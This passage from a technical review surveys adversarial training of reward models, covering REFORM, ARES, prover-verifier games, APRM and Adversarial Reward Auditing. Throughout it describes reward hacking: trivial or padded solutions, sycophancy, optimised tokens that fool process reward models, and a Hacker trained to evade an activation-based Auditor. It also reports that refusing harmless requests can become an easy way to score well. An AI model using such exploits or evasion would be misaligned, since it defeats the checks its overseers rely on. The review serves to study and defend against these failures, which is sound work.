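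Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the gains to higher scores for responses that the old reward model had wrongly rated low. The score for a plain factual answer about what crack cocaine is rose from −19.6 under the old model to 6.1 under the new one. The score for sensible advice to an environmental regulator who was offered favours rose from −11.2 to 9.0. The score for instructions for robbing a gas station also rose, from −13.4 to −4.8, but remained negative.

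These corrections could be useful in RLHF, because a policy can't learn to write good answers if its reward model gives them low scores. But the experiments measured only harm, so a policy that refused more often would also have seemed to improve. In one published example, a PPO policy responds to a question about controlling a pigeon population with text about whether it is allowed to answer directly. That response would probably score well on harm, but it doesn't help the user.

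The PPO runs also stopped early, and best-of-16 moves the output only a short distance from the original model (a KL of about 1.8), so neither optimizes very hard against the reward model. Adv-RM's main benefit appeared after the policy's performance had peaked, and these experiments can't show whether REFORM has a similar benefit.

### ARES: asking for a harmful response and a safe one

REFORM changes the wording of a response until the reward model misjudges it. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the situation in which the response appears. A reward model that recognises a harmful answer to a blunt request may miss it when the request sounds like ordinary professional work.

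A language model called the Safety Mentor writes the requests. Each request combines a harmful topic (6 categories), an identity for the person asking (10), a task (8), and a way of making the request seem reasonable (12). This gives 5,760 combinations, before counting the specific options within each category. The Safety Mentor also writes two responses to every request, one that gives the harmful help and one that safely declines. A separate safety classifier discards requests that turn out to be harmless.

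Liang and colleagues, at Stony Brook University and Amazon, used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for this, altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. ARES never trains the Safety Mentor or tunes the harmful response against the reward model, so the errors it finds occur in ordinary fluent text. During RLHF, a policy is more likely to write such text than the meaningless or badly spelled responses that stronger attacks produce.

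The policy answers each request too, and an LLM judge rates its answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (extremely harmful). The reward model scores the policy's answer and the Safety Mentor's two responses. Four outcomes are possible, shown here with invented scores:

| Policy's answer | Score for the harmful text | Score for the safe response | What failed | Used to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 8 | Nothing | – |
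| Safe | 12 | 8 | The reward model | The reward model |
| Harmful | 2 | 8 | The policy | The policy |
| Harmful | 14 | 8 | Both | Both |

The harmful text is the policy's own answer if that answer is harmful, and otherwise comes from the Safety Mentor. Liang and colleagues describe the reward model's scores as high or low without giving a cutoff.

Joint failures, in the last row, are the most dangerous because the policy already gives the harmful answer and the reward model rewards it. If only the policy fails, the reward model's scores will correct it during RLHF. If only the reward model fails, the policy is not yet exploiting the error.

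### Searching where failures are common

After 500 rounds in which every ingredient is equally likely, ARES starts to favour those that have led to failures. An ingredient's weight $w$ changes after each success to

$$w' = \min\Big( w \cdot \Big(1 + 0.2\,\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\,\min\Big(\frac{s_{\text{RM}}}{40},\, 1\Big)\Big),\; 0.15 \Big)$$

where $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's harm rating and $s_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. A joint failure with a harm rating of 5 and a reward of 20 raises the weight by 30%. A failure of the policy alone, with the same harm rating and a reward of 0, raises it by 20%. So the search leans toward joint failures, but only moderately. The cap of 0.15 prevents a single ingredient from dominating, and the category it belongs to also gains weight, which leads ARES to try related ingredients.

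The adaptive search led to safer policies than choosing ingredients uniformly. On HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests, 95% of answers were safe after the adaptive search and 88% after the uniform one. On StrongReject, a similar test, the shares were 97% and 91%.

ARES continued until it had found 4,000 failures, and 63.5% of its attempts succeeded. This rate covers all three kinds of failure. Liang and colleagues don't report how many of the 4,000 were joint failures, which are the main reason for the method. The search took 9 hours on eight A100 processors and repairing both models took another 4, for a total of 104 A100-hours. This is much less than Adv-RM's 672, but the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters and the reward model 4 billion.

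### Why the reward model comes first

Liang and colleagues repair the reward model with preference pairs whose chosen response is the safe one. The rejected response comes from the Safety Mentor if only the reward model failed, and from the policy if the policy failed too. They add general preference data and a dataset of harmless requests that look harmful, so that the reward model doesn't learn to favour refusals regardless of the request.

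The policy trains only after the reward model is repaired, because training the policy first would make joint failures worse. It trains on the requests that it had answered harmfully. The training algorithm, Dr. GRPO, compares the rewards of four answers to each request, much as RLOO does in Adv-RM. Suppose two answers are harmful and two are refusals. In a joint failure, the old reward model might give the harmful answers 14 and the refusals 8. The harmful answers score above the average of 11, so training makes them more likely. If the repaired model gives the harmful answers 2 and the refusals 9, the refusals score above the average of 5.5, and training makes them more likely instead.

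The experiments support repairing the reward model, though less strongly than this argument suggests. When Liang and colleagues trained the policy on 3,000 requests from ARES but kept the original reward model, the share of safe answers on StrongReject still rose from 79% before any safety training to 94%, and on HarmBench it rose from 75% to 86%. So the original reward model could already correct much of the policy's behaviour, probably because many of the failures came from the policy alone.

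Repairing the reward model as well as the policy raised the HarmBench figure to 91% with 2,000 examples and 95% with 4,000. The 2,000-example result is the stronger evidence because it beat the policy-only version with fewer examples. Liang and colleagues didn't test training the policy before the reward model, so the case for training the reward model first rests on argument rather than experiment.

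### What the repair achieved

The main comparison used the same two steps with a general safety dataset of 10,800 preference pairs in place of the 4,000 examples from ARES. The figures are percentages:

| Test | Before | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongReject | 79 | 94 | 97 |
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| Safe answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74 | 82 | 96 |
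| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 80 | 77 | 82 |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 48 | 61 | 56 |

The ARES policy was safer than the policy trained on general safety data on all three tests, including the one built from data similar to that general dataset. It also refused slightly more harmless requests and showed less knowledge. Results were nearly the same when a model from another developer served as the Safety Mentor.

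An LLM judge decided which answers were safe, as it had when ARES selected the training data. Liang and colleagues checked the judge by having three security researchers label 100 answers from the search. The researchers agreed with every "safe" verdict and with 96% of the "unsafe" ones. This check covered the policy's answers but not the pairs that the Safety Mentor wrote, which depend on whether that model followed its instructions.

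The reward model's average safety score on RewardBench also rose, from 93.2% to 97.6%. Most of the gain came from a set of requests that a model should decline, where accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. Scores for chat and reasoning fell by less than half a point. Accuracy on harmless requests fell from 95.2% to 93.4%, so the reward model had become slightly biased toward refusals.

This side effect grew when Liang and colleagues left out the dataset of harmless requests. The policy then gave safe answers to 99% of StrongReject but wrongly refused 19% of the harmless requests in XSTest, almost twice as many as with the full mixture. When the safe response is always the preferred one in a pair, refusing becomes an easy way to score well. Leaving out the general preference data lowered the MMLU score from 56% to 51%.

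Finally, they ran the search again on the repaired models, and the share of attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. If this counts all three kinds of failure, as the first figure did, the reward model was at fault in at most 4.3% of attempts. Most of the remaining failures involved ambiguous requests, where people might disagree about what a safe answer is. But the second search used the same ingredients as the first, and the repaired models had trained on thousands of requests from the first search. ARES covers only single exchanges in text. Its categories concern harm, so it would not find a reward model that overrates answers with missing punctuation, as one of Adv-RM's targets did.

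## APRM: a generator of false reasoning steps for models that check mathematics

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check a language model's answer against it, so no second reward model or LLM judge has to estimate whether the response is bad. The methods described so far lacked this source of labels. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used known answers to train an attacker against a model that checks whole solutions. A later method, adversarially trained process reward models (APRM), uses an attacker that corrupts single steps. A program still supplies the labels, but a single step is harder to check than a final answer.

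### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a language model to write solutions that people could check easily. When they trained a model only to get right answers to school mathematics problems, its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. They therefore added a much smaller model, the verifier, to score the solutions. The prompt tells the larger model, the prover, to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a sneaky prover earns it for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. The sneaky prover is therefore an attacker whose target reward model is the verifier.

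Each round begins by training a new verifier with the Bradley-Terry loss on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers. The prover then trains against this verifier. If a solution scores above the average for its problem and role, its reward is the difference, made negative if its answer doesn't fit the role. All other solutions get a reward of −1. Suppose a sneaky prover writes a wrong solution that scores 1.5 above average, a correct one that scores 0.5 above, and two that score below. Their rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. A sneaky prover can therefore be penalized less for a convincing correct solution than for an unconvincing wrong one.

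Over five rounds, the verifiers generally became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues measured this by training separate sneaky provers and counting the steps until they succeeded. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute remained vulnerable to two of three attacks until the last round. One with a hundredth of that compute resisted all three after the first round, for at least 8,000 training steps. People who had 45 seconds per solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, though the latter result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

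Another reward prioritized the prover's role by giving −2 to every solution that didn't fit it. Under this reward, later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

They also tried a version without roles, in which the prover maximised only the verifier's score until its own accuracy fell below 20%. They then added the prover's right and wrong solutions to the next verifier's training data. This usually delayed over-optimization in later rounds. Over-optimized policies made poor attackers in the Adv-RM experiments, but they can still supply useful training data when the answers are known, because a program can pick out the wrong solutions.

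Labeling solutions by checking them against known answers requires a known answer for every training problem, and it doesn't identify which step in a wrong solution failed. It also counts a faulty derivation as correct if it happens to reach the right answer.

### Models that score each step

A process reward model avoids some of these limits by scoring each step of a solution. Developers use the scores to steer the language model working on the problem (the solver) or as rewards for training it.

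Overrated steps do more lasting damage than underrated ones. *OC-PRM*, by Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, shows that when a developer samples many solutions and keeps the best-scoring one, false positives limit how much extra samples can improve accuracy, while false negatives mainly increase the number of samples needed. Suppose half of a solver's solutions are correct. A reward model that rejects every wrong solution and half of the correct ones only slows the search. One that accepts every correct solution and a tenth of the wrong ones will select a correct solution about 91% of the time, however many the solver writes.

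Reinforcement learning can exploit such errors quickly. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With a reward model from Skywork, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With one from Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which scored well because it contains no mistake and Qwen's reward model checks for mistakes rather than progress.

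The low accuracy is partly due to the policy's size, since a model this small would struggle with AIME problems under any reward. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. The rise in the score is better evidence against the reward models. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average score from the Skywork model fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain.

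The same Skywork model was also easy to attack with gradients. Adding 100 optimised tokens to wrong solutions raised the average score it gave them from 0.24 to 0.95, and the tokens worked nearly as well on new problems. The Qwen model resisted this attack, even though reinforcement learning had exploited it within 100 steps.

Before APRM, *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker to rewrite single correct steps. A solver then completes the problem several times from each version of the step. The new step counts as wrong if at least 75% of the completions from the original reach the right answer and none from the new step do. This kind of test is necessary because a model told to write an error often fails to write a damaging one. Only 21.5% of the initial attacker's steps caused the solver to fail, and 33.6% did after two rounds of training. However, the test discards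 errors that the solver notices and corrects, and it could count a correct but confusing step as wrong.

The model that learned to detect these errors improved from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a benchmark with human labels for individual steps. It improved only while the attacker was strong enough to challenge it. When Chen and colleagues added data from a match in which the attacker fooled it just 13.2% of the time, its accuracy dropped from 76.8% to 72.0%.

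### The game in APRM

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (ICML 2026), Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use an attacker, the Generator, that rewrites a correct step from a reference solution. Instead of using the repeated completions, a program compares the rewritten step with the original. The process reward model reads the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, and judges whether the rewritten step is correct.

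Take the equation 2x + 4 = 14, with the reference step "Subtract 4 from both sides to get 2x = 10." The attacker might change the result to 2x = 18, or it might only change the wording:

| Attacker's step | Verdict | Attacker earns | Reward model earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 4 from both sides to get 2x = 18 | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Subtract 4 from both sides to get 2x = 18 | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
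| Taking 4 from each side leaves 2x = 10 | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Taking 4 from each side leaves 2x = 10 | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The attacker gains a point for an error that the reward model misses, scores zero for one it catches, and loses a point for a correct step. A subtle change risks being correct, but it can still score higher on average than an obvious error. Suppose an obvious error passes 10% of the time, for an average score of 0.1. If a subtler change is wrong 80% of the time, and passes half the time when it is wrong, it averages 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, so training favours the subtler change.

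The attacker's reward resembles the role-first reward that worked poorly for Kirchner and colleagues, since a correct step always earns the minimum. APRM has some protection against the problem they suspected, because its attacker must stay close to the existing step it edits, which leaves less room for a recognisable style.

### How a program decides that a step is wrong

Juneja and colleagues call the program an oracle. It first checks that the new step is a plausible variant of the reference step. The new step must be between half and twice the length of the reference step, and an edit-distance measure limits how many characters may change. A small language model also compares the meanings of the two steps, and their similarity must be between 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical.

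The oracle then looks for errors, using algebra software to test whether the equations in the two steps are equivalent. It also compares their values at particular numbers. It checks for division by zero, theorems used outside their conditions, inconsistent units, and changes to the numbers, names, operators and variables. It can also compare the order of operations with that in the reference solution. In the example, 2x − 10 and 2x − 18 differ by 8, so the equations are not equivalent and the step is wrong.

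But a difference from the reference isn't always an error. Suppose the attacker writes "Subtract 4 from both sides and halve to get x = 5." The step is correct, and only about a quarter of its characters would have to change to match the reference. If the software represents each equation as its left side minus its right, it will compare 2x − 10 with x − 5 and find them not equivalent. At x = 1 they equal −8 and −4, so the numerical test also treats them as different. Correct steps written mostly in words can also be mistaken for errors, because changing "12 inches" to "1 foot" alters both a number and a unit without making the step false.

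Mislabelled steps like these would reward the attacker for writing correct steps instead of errors. A good reward model will accept x = 5, so the attacker earns +1 and the reward model loses a point. Valid shortcuts are easier to get past a good reward model than real errors, so an attacker that discovers them is rewarded for writing more. The reward model would then learn to reject correct steps that differ from the reference solution.

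The upper limit of 0.9 on similarity could exclude some of the subtlest errors, because a sentence with one changed digit often still scores very high on similarity of meaning. The printed rule for combining the tests counts a step as wrong only if every test signals an error. But a simple slip such as 2x = 18 involves no misused theorem and no units, so the software presumably skips tests that don't apply.

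The best available check on the labels is indirect. Juneja and colleagues compared several process reward models with human judgments of individual steps, and APRM had the highest accuracy, precision and recall. A reward model that had learned to reject many valid steps would probably have done worse, but the comparison doesn't measure how often the oracle is wrong.

Building the errors from templates gives more control over the labels. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes pairs of solutions in which a program controls and verifies the first faulty step, and the rest of the solution follows from it. However, the templates may not cover the variety of mistakes that language models make in open-ended reasoning. APRM's attacker can find errors that no template covers, but its labels are less certain.

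### Training the two models

Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B and train on MATH, a dataset of competition problems with written solutions. Training alternates between them, updating one five times while the other stays fixed. Half of the reward model's examples are reference steps, and the rest are errors from the current attacker and earlier versions of it. Including the earlier versions keeps the reward model from losing its ability to detect older errors. A full run took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for the strongest alternative method.

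One published example shows how the attacks changed during training. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The problem asks for the probability of a 2 on the next roll. After 500 training steps, the attacker miscounted the odd faces. After 1,000, it doubled all the faces after an odd roll, instead of just the odd ones. After 3,000, it correctly calculated the chance of a 2 as 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but gave the two cases equal weight and got 1/4. The first roll has a 1/3 chance of being odd, so the right answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

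The last error is a good test for a reward model because all the arithmetic is correct. However, the step is so much longer than the reference step that it would exceed the oracle's limit on edits. Either the example didn't go through the oracle as described, or the program applied the limit differently.

### What the theorems cover

Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. A strategy assigns a probability to each step the attacker could write or each verdict the reward model could give. Because steps have a maximum length, the number of possible steps is finite, and a standard theorem then guarantees an equilibrium. Even at equilibrium, the reward model would be only as accurate as the oracle's labels.

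A second theorem concerns reaching the equilibrium. With ordinary gradient updates, two opponents can circle endlessly, each responding to the other's last move. APRM uses optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) instead:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\big(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $z_t$ contains both players' parameters, $F$ gives the gradients of their losses, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If a gradient was 1.0 at the last step and is 0.8 now, the update uses 0.6, as if the gradient had already fallen by another 0.2. Each player's objective also includes a KL penalty and a bonus for varied choices. According to the theorem, the distance to the equilibrium then shrinks exponentially.

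Juneja and colleagues note in a footnote that these results concern probabilities, but training adjusts network weights. There may be no single setting of the weights that produces the equilibrium strategies, and even if there is, gradient training may not find it. They don't claim to have found the equilibrium.

The convergence argument has another weakness. It relies on the penalties making each player's objective strongly concave (curving downward everywhere) in that player's own strategy, but this doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. For example, two drivers who meet on a road both gain by following the same convention. A small bonus for varied choices still leaves two stable conventions, left and right, so there is no unique equilibrium to converge to. APRM's penalties have a weight of only 0.01, and the argument doesn't establish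 that this is large enough for its payoffs.

Both additions improved accuracy in experiments. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 84.7% for the full method, compared with 80.4% without the bonus for varied choices, 78.7% without OGDA, and 77.9% without either.

### How much the solvers improved

Juneja and colleagues tested APRM by using it to supervise four solvers as they wrote solutions, with up to five attempts at each step. The strongest baseline was ReST-MCTS, which explores many continuations of a solution and labels steps by whether they lead to the right answer. They report that APRM raised accuracy over ReST-MCTS by 3.4 points on average, and by 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems unlike those in the training data.

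The individual results in their tables support smaller gains. These are plain averages over the four solvers, in per cent:

| Benchmark | ReST-MCTS | APRM |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.3 | 88.5 |
| JEEBench | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4 | 78.6 |
| AIME25 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| AMC | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| All five | 73.0 | 75.3 |

The average gain is 2.3 points. The gain is 3.1 points on JEEBench and 5.2 on OlympiadBench, which is the largest. A draft passage in the paper's appendix also says the largest gain is on OlympiadBench, so the figure in the text may be attached to the wrong benchmark. The AIME25 and AMC headings also appear to be swapped.

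The averages printed in the paper imply a gain of 4.6 points, which doesn't match 3.4 either. The gain is that large mostly because of one solver, Gemma-3-27B, whose printed averages are 72.6 and 85.2. No single weighting of the five benchmarks could produce that 12.6-point gap, since APRM's largest lead on any one of them was 6.4 points.

The smaller gains still fit the method's purpose, because APRM helped on all four unfamiliar benchmarks, though not on MATH500, which resembles the training data. It also beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points with every solver on SciBench, a set of university science problems. With the weakest solver, however, a prompting method that explores several lines of reasoning did better than both, scoring 47.6% to APRM's 43.2%.

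Two further baselines bear more directly on the value of an attacker that keeps learning. One process reward model trained on a fixed set of hard errors, and another used an adaptation of Adv-RM. Juneja and colleagues tested both with two solvers, and the plain averages over the five benchmarks are:

| Reward model | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM, adapted to steps | 76.1 | 59.9 |
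| Fixed hard errors | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| ReST-MCTS | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| APRM | 83.3 | 81.8 |

APRM beats training on a fixed set of errors by 3.3 and 5.6 points, which is the best evidence that adapting the attacks matters. With GPT-OSS-120B, though, most of that lead comes from OlympiadBench. The comparison also depends on how good the fixed set was.

Adv-RM may have performed poorly partly because of how it was adapted. Juneja and colleagues describe filtering the steps by the variance of the scores instead of Adv-RM's weighted difference. The labels may matter even more, because a low score from a second reward model is a less reliable sign of an error when a true step and a false one differ by a single digit.

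Replacing the 8-billion-parameter attacker with a 13-billion-parameter one raised solver accuracy more than enlarging the reward model did, which suggests that improving the attacker helps more. Enlarging both raised accuracy by about 3.8 points. The 13-billion-parameter model was the older Llama 2, so size was not the only difference.

APRM still accepted some flawed solutions, including one that applied the Alternating Series Test to a series whose terms don't strictly alternate and another that used Jensen's inequality where the function wasn't concave throughout. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the attacker seldom writes errors like these. The oracle may also contribute to the problem, because checking a theorem's conditions takes more than comparing two expressions.

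### Using the scores to train a policy

Juneja and colleagues also used APRM to train a solver, Gemma-3-12B, by reinforcement learning. The reward combined the correctness of the final answer with the process reward model's scores. Average accuracy on the same five benchmarks rose from 46.4% to 56.9%, compared with 52.5% when ReST-MCTS replaced APRM and 49.8% when the reward depended only on the final answer.

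*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows that a more detailed reward can help a policy learn but can also be exploited. The policy had to explain a decision by naming the features behind it, and an exact program could score each explanation. Rewarding only the outcome gave the policy nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps, while rewarding explanations with the exact program raised the policy's score from 0.73 to 0.87. When weakened versions of the program supplied the reward, policies failed in several ways that those versions' scores didn't reveal. For example, one policy learned to list eight features when only three mattered.

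A policy could similarly exploit APRM's reward by splitting its work into many safe, trivial steps. That reward adds up the probabilities that each step is correct, so ten steps at 0.9 earn 9.0 while four steps at 0.95 earn 3.8. The reward for the final answer discourages empty solutions like the one that fooled Qwen's reward model, but it doesn't discourage padding a correct solution.

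## Adversarial Reward Auditing: training a detector alongside the attacker

Most of the methods so far retrain the reward model on the responses that fooled it. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), which Beigi and colleagues introduced in February 2026, leaves the reward model unchanged and uses the attacker's responses to train a detector. During RLHF, the policy then gets little reward when the detector flags a high score as undeserved.

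Beigi and colleagues call the attacker the Hacker and the detector the Auditor. In the first stage, the two train against each other. In the second, a policy trains on the reward model's score, which is lowered when the Auditor suspects an exploit (a response that scores high because of a flaw in the reward model).

### What the Auditor reads

Before a reward model outputs a score, it turns the prompt and response into internal activations, which in these experiments are a list of 4,096 numbers. Reducing that list to a single score loses most of the information. For example, a careful correction and a flattering falsehood can both score 0.9 even though their activations differ.

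The Auditor is a small neural network that takes the reward model's activations and outputs a confidence score, between 0 and 1, that the response is genuine. It has 25 to 50 million parameters, less than 1% as many as the policies in the experiments. Running it takes little extra compute because the reward model already computes the activations.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) provides separate evidence that a reward model's activations can reveal exploits. It examines InfoRM, a reward model that learns to discard information irrelevant to human preferences. In InfoRM's internal representation, reward-hacked responses lay far from the SFT model's responses, while normal RLHF responses stayed close. Measuring this distance doesn't require an attacker, but it flags every unusual response, including unusually good ones. ARA's Auditor instead learns from examples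 of both genuine and exploitative responses.

### How the Hacker earns its reward

The Hacker is a language model that trains with PPO to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{H}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's confidence, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The first term rewards a high score and the second rewards passing as genuine, while the KL penalty makes gibberish less likely.

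The logarithm greatly reduces the Hacker's reward when the Auditor detects it. Ignoring the penalty, a response with a score of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.90 if the Auditor's confidence is 0.9, but only 0.15 if the confidence is 0.2. The reward also falls faster at lower confidence. A drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the reward by 0.06, while a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.35.

Like the over-optimized policies in the Adv-RM experiments, the Hacker can earn its reward with either an exploit or a good answer, so ARA needs a way to tell the two apart.

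### Picking out the exploits

For each of the Hacker's responses, Beigi and colleagues calculate a selection score:

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ is the excess reward, or how far the response's score exceeds a baseline. $C$ measures whether the response gained that score in the way a good response would. Subtracting the activations of a rejected response from those of the chosen one gives the direction in which activations change when a response gets better according to human judges. $C$ is close to 1 if the activations of the Hacker's response align with that direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated to it.

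Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In the human preference data, the chosen response politely says that it is Canberra, and the rejected one agrees with the user. The Hacker writes two responses, with these invented values:

| Hacker's response | Excess reward $G$ | Agreement $C$ | Selection score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Canberra and explains why people often think of Sydney | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.030 |
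| Praises the user's knowledge and agrees at length | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.315 |

The two responses have nearly the same excess reward, but the flattering one has a selection score ten times as high. The Auditor uses responses with high selection scores as its negatives, or examples of exploitation.

The rule can fail in both directions. If the labellers had preferred the flattering response in the original pair, the preference direction would point toward flattery. The second response might then have an agreement of 0.9 and a selection score of only 0.035, and the Auditor would never learn to catch it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures which agree with the preference direction, or which come from faulty preference data, may need other remedies.

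A response can also be good in a different way from the chosen one. If the chosen response is a long explanation, a correct one-line answer might have an excess reward of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.3. Its selection score of 0.21 is much closer to the exploit's score than to the other good answer's, so it could end up among the negatives.

Beigi and colleagues report a verified exploit yield of 0.71 for the Hacker. If that is the share of selected responses that really were exploits, 29% of the negatives were mislabeled.

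ARA uses ground-truth metrics to confirm that its positive examples, the responses of genuine quality, are good. This requirement is demanding, and a developer who can meet it with an answer key or hidden tests could build those into the reward and would have less need for an Auditor. ARA would be most valuable if an Auditor trained on tasks with such checks also worked on tasks without them.

### Training the two together

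After 200 warm-up steps, the Hacker gets five updates for every Auditor update. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 makes the Auditor's updates depend on whether the Hacker is evading it, so the Auditor doesn't keep training on exploits it already detects. A replay buffer of 1,000 earlier examples keeps the Auditor from forgetting old exploits when the Hacker moves on to new ones. APRM similarly keeps errors from earlier versions of its attacker.

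With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, shrinking the buffer from 1,000 examples to 250 raised the final policy's rate of sycophancy from 36.4% to 40.7% and its rate of cheating on programming tasks from 18.4% to 25.0%. Doubling the buffer to 2,000 changed almost nothing.

The Auditor's loss has two parts. A cross-entropy term trains it to label each response as genuine or exploitative, and a contrastive term pulls its representations of similar examples together while pushing genuine and exploitative ones apart. Beigi and colleagues evaluated the Auditor by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen genuine response as more likely to be genuine than a randomly chosen exploit. Guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over the three kinds of exploit they studied, the AUC was 0.76 with cross-entropy alone, 0.73 with the contrastive term alone, and 0.82 with both.

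The best evidence that the Hacker should be trained to evade detection comes from varying $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was 0.1, the Hacker had little incentive to avoid detection, the Auditor's AUC was 0.75, and the final policy cheated on 29.6% of programming tasks. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced cheating only from 18.4% to 17.5%, while helpfulness fell from 78.6 to 73.9. At 1.0, the Hacker may write responses so close to genuine ones that the Auditor learns to flag good answers, although Beigi and colleagues don't test this explanation.

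Training took about 72 hours on eight NVIDIA A40 processors, or 576 GPU-hours.

### Multiplying the reward by the Auditor's confidence

In the second stage, the policy trains on

$$r(x,y) \cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

together with a KL penalty of weight 0.05. With $\gamma = 0$ the Auditor has no effect, and higher values make its suspicion more expensive. Take two responses that the reward model scores at 0.90, one with a confidence of 0.9 and the other with 0.2. With $\gamma = 2$, the first keeps a reward of 0.73 and the second only 0.04.

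Beigi and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ up to 8. The policies were most useful at $\gamma = 2$ for sycophancy and length, and at $\gamma = 3$ for programming. Up to those values, suppressing exploits also made the policies better at the task. Finding the best value requires a measure of true quality, which a developer may not have.

Multiplication works only if the scores are positive. If an exploit scored −2, a confidence of 0.2 would raise its reward to −0.08, and the policy would gain by looking suspicious. Even when all scores are positive, the result depends on the zero point, which a developer has to choose for Bradley-Terry scores. Adding 1 to every score would change nothing in ordinary RLHF, but it would more than double the reward that the exploit above loses. Beigi and colleagues report scores between 0 and 1, which avoids the sign problem.

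They also tested whether the Hacker could train on this same gated reward. These invented examples show why that works badly, with $\lambda = 0.5$, $\gamma = 2$ and no KL penalty:

| Response | Score | Auditor's confidence | Hacker's usual reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Exploit that usually passes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Exploit that the Auditor catches | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

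The usual reward slightly favours the exploit that passes, which is the most useful example for training the Auditor. The gated reward favours the good answer, which is right for a policy but not for a Hacker, which is meant to find exploits. In the experiment, the gated reward lowered the exploit yield from 0.71 to 0.44, and the final policy's hacking rate rose from 36.4% to 39.8%. Replacing the logarithm with a linear penalty for detection gave results in between, with a yield of 0.63.

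### Telling exploits from good answers that score equally well

The Auditor is useful only if it can separate responses that the reward model cannot. Beigi and colleagues tested this with 500 genuine responses and 500 known exploits, all with reward scores above 0.85. They also asked GPT-4 to rate each response from 0 (probably an exploit) to 1 (genuine) after reading the text. The averages were:

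| Responses | Auditor | GPT-4 | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Exploits | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Gap | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

The reward model's tiny gap follows from how Adversarial Reward Auditing chose the responses. The comparison with GPT-4 is more informative because it shows that the activations helped a small classifier outperform a much larger model that read the text. However, the Auditor had an advantage because it had trained on these kinds of exploits, while GPT-4 had only a prompt.

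An average confidence of 0.19 can hide the errors that matter most. Every exploit might get about 0.19, or four in five might get 0.05 and the fifth 0.75. In the second case, a fifth of the exploits would keep about 56% of their reward with $\gamma = 2$, and a policy could learn to produce those.

The AUC suggests that mistakes of this kind occur. It was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for programming, so when a random exploit was compared with a random genuine response, the Auditor gave the exploit the higher confidence roughly one time in five. The AUC would be close to 1 if nearly all exploits had a confidence around 0.19 and nearly all genuine responses had one around 0.82.

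The best size for the Auditor depended on the exploit. Performance levelled off at 25 million parameters for length, 35 million for sycophancy and 50 million for programming. An Auditor with 85 million was less than 2% better, while with only 5 to 10 million, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.76. The best size probably varied because excessive length is easy to detect from the activations, while cheating on a test can look much like ordinary code.

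### How the policies changed

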